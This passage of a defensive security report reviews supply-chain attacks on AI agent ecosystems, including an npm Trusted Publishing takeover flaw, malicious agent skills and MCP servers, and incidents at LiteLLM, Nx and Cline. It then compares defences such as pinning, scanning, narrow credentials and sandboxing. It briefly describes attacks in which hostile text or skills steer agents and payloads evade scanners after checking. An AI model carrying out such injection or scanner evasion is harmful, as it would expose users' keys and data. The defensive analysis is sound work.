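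The attack worked only if the maintainer had set up Trusted Publishing for a repository but never published from it, and had later renamed, moved or deleted that repository, freeing its old name. An attacker who registered the name could then publish as the trusted project. Bloom tested the whole attack on a package of its own. The resulting release had valid provenance, but the record named the attacker's repository.

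Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. They averaged several hundred downloads each, so most were probably little used. Myers said that nobody knows whether attackers exploited the flaw (Zorz, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*).

Bloom reported it on 6 June and GitHub confirmed it three days later. According to Bloom, GitHub last replied on 8 July and left six later messages unanswered. On 2 October GitHub announced that unused configurations would expire after 48 hours, and that the first successful release would tie the package to the repository's permanent number. This closes the gap for new configurations, but Zorz notes that GitHub didn't say whether the gap is also closed for packages published before the change.

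### Scanning packages and skills

Scanners have been good at detecting packages with recognizably malicious code, as in the TanStack case. Since September, npm has also required a malware scan before a maintainer can approve a staged release.

Scanners do worse with skills. Badlani and Bansal describe a June test in which a security company got a harmless fake skill past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. The skill loaded its payload from a link whose contents could change after the check, and it reportedly reached about 26,000 agents. The cloned Paperclip skills turned malicious days after they appeared on skills.sh. To catch such changes, a registry would have to rescan skills, and everything they link to, for as long as it lists them.

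Scanners also need to read the instructions written for agents, where Li and colleagues found between 6.6 and 22.8 times as many risky installation commands as in the installation scripts. False alarms take time to sort out. The two researchers who did the labelling needed about two person-months in all, which is far too slow for a registry that receives new skills every day. Badlani and Bansal cite a survey by Vectra AI in which security staff left 63% of alerts unaddressed on a typical day.

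Some attacks contain nothing for a scanner to find when someone installs the component. Chu's survey found no published defence against attacks through the agent ecosystem that build up over several sessions or wait for a trigger, though it may have missed defences that companies have.

Scanners also need restricted access themselves, as Trivy showed at LiteLLM.

### Narrower credentials and faster revocation

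Narrower credentials would have made more difference to the October attack on LiteLLM than any other defence, because the agent platform's token allowed far more than proposing changes. Excessive token permissions were also a problem for Smithery's build machine and the Amazon Q extension. Restricting Drift's tokens to its own IP addresses would probably have stopped the thieves, who mostly connected through Tor.

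Cline is the main exception, because its issue-sorting agent already had few permissions and the attack went through a shared cache. In June, GitHub stopped less trusted workflows from changing caches that other workflows use. Short token lifetimes have limits too, since the malware in Microsoft Agent Framework could request fresh tokens for as long as it ran. The main drawback of narrow permissions is the work of figuring out what each agent needs and updating the list when its tasks change.

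Promptly revoking exposed credentials would have prevented the 19 March attack on Trivy, the October attack on LiteLLM and the Cline release, because each owner knew about the exposure and had time to act. It would also have prevented the second stage of the Nx attack, when the thieves used stolen GitHub tokens two days later to make private repositories public. It couldn't have helped the owner of the Langflow server whose Amazon key an intruder copied and used within nine minutes.

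GitHub now lets anyone who finds a leaked GitHub OAuth token report it for revocation, and in June it gave large customers a way to revoke all of one user's credentials at once. Neither would have covered LiteLLM's leaked master key, which belonged to LiteLLM's own software. Owners therefore need their own list of what each exposed file contained. After replacing a credential, they should also try the old one to check that the system rejects it. Replacing every credential at once is disruptive, which may be why owners put it off.

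### Limits on outgoing connections

Allowing a machine to contact only a short list of addresses would probably have stopped the malware in Microsoft Agent Framework from sending anything to webhook.site, and both LiteLLM releases from reaching their lookalike domains. This defence suits a gateway well because a gateway mostly needs to contact model providers and its own database.

Restricting outbound connections works badly when the attacker sends data to an address that the company has to allow. The Nx malware uploaded stolen data to GitHub, and postmark-mcp sent copies of emails through Postmark. An attacker who reads a file through an n8n form receives it in the server's reply, with no new outgoing connection. The Drift attackers took data directly from Salesforce.

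Agents that browse the web need broad access, so a short list of allowed sites would keep them from working. GitHub is building a firewall for its pipelines, but the July test version logged connections without blocking them. A log would still have helped LiteLLM investigate a strange upload.

### Sandboxing

A program in a sandbox can use only the files, credentials and connections that its owner puts in the sandbox. Sandboxing would have limited the damage from malicious skills, the Nx malware and the LiteLLM package on FutureSearch's laptop, because the malware would have found few of the user's keys. In the Nx attack, settings that confined Gemini to one folder limited the damage in this way on some machines.

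Sandboxing helps a gateway much less, because the gateway needs its provider keys to work and malware inside the sandbox can read them too. The same applies to an email agent with a hostile MCP server. Sandboxing also takes effort on developers' machines, where a coding agent often needs access to the project, the test database and a GitHub login.

Limiting when code runs takes less effort. Version 12 of npm turns off installation scripts by default, which would have blocked the trigger in the Nx and Cline releases. It wouldn't have stopped the MemOS malware, which ran when the agent started, or the Python packages that used .pth files. Not passing skill commands through a shell, as Li and colleagues advise, is a similar measure.

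### Login by default

Langflow could stop many attacks by requiring a login from the start. Unit 42 recorded an attack that failed on a server with auto-login turned off, which suggests that this defence would work. Owners would lose a little convenience when first trying the software or showing it to somebody.

In April, OX Security reported a flaw in software for MCP connections that could let an attacker run commands on a server. LiteLLM used that software only behind its login, so an attacker needed a valid key first. A login can't help if the flaw is in the login check, as with CVE-2026-42208, or if the system accepts an impostor, as ServiceNow did. It also can't protect a form that the owner has deliberately opened to the public.

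Exposure seems to be growing. Badlani and Bansal cite Trend Micro, which counted 7,000 MCP servers on the internet in April 2026, nearly five times the 1,467 it found in October 2025.

### What official and industry guidance asks

ASI04, the supply-chain entry in OWASP's December 2025 list for agentic applications, concerns components that agents load while running, so an inventory made before deployment soon goes out of date. Badlani and Bansal recommend treating every skill and MCP server as untrusted code, tracking its credentials from issue to revocation, and monitoring what it does.

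Owners outside the US government can also use CISA's list of exploited flaws to decide what to patch first. CISA has been slow to list Langflow flaws, so the list is better as a minimum set of flaws to patch than as a warning system.

The procurement example in the joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners supports limiting permissions even for components that seem unimportant. The FBI's July alert on TeamPCP supports replacing credentials widely after an attack.

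Changes to default settings may matter more than guidance, since they also protect people who never read it. In June, GitHub changed its standard tool for fetching code so that workflows with the risky pull_request_target trigger no longer fetch an outsider's code unless the owner allows it. That would probably have blocked the first theft from Trivy, but not the Nx attack, in which the hostile text was in a title. Attackers also adapt, and the August attack on an npm package used a different trigger, issue_comment. In October, npm stopped accepting publishing requests from workflows started by that trigger.

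GitHub's July summary lists eleven such changes but gives no figures for attacks prevented. The evidence that these defences work still comes mostly from individual cases.

### Defences and cases compared

The table assumes that the affected owner, user or maintainer had the defence fully in place.

| Defence | Would probably have stopped | Would have limited | Little or no help |
|---|---|---|---|
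| Pinning with hashes | Both LiteLLM releases, Trivy's moved tags, MemOS, Microsoft Agent Framework, Cline release | Nx, because Nx Console ignored pins | Langflow, n8n, Drift, ServiceNow, Context7 |
| One-day wait | Both LiteLLM releases, Telnyx, Nx, Cline release, Microsoft Agent Framework | Unclear for MemOS and postmark-mcp | Trivy's moved tags, cloned skills, XZ Utils |
| Publishing without stored tokens, with provenance | Later use of stolen tokens, as in LiteLLM's March release | Nx, Cline, MemOS | LiteLLM in October, Red Hat, postmark-mcp |
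| Scanning | Some recognizably malicious packages and skills | TanStack, through early detection | Cloned skills at first, skills with no malicious code, ServiceNow |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Smithery | Both LiteLLM attacks, Amazon Q, Drift, Microsoft Agent Framework | Cline, postmark-mcp, ServiceNow |
| Prompt revocation | Trivy on 19 March, LiteLLM in October, Cline release | Nx, Context.ai and Vercel | Langflow key used within minutes |
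| Limits on outgoing connections | Data theft by Microsoft Agent Framework malware and both LiteLLM releases | MemOS | Nx, postmark-mcp, n8n, Drift |
| Sandboxing | None completely | Nx, ClawHavoc, cloned skills | LiteLLM gateways, postmark-mcp, Drift |
| Login by default | Many attacks on Langflow | Langflow servers with public workflows | n8n's public forms, CVE-2026-42208, ServiceNow |
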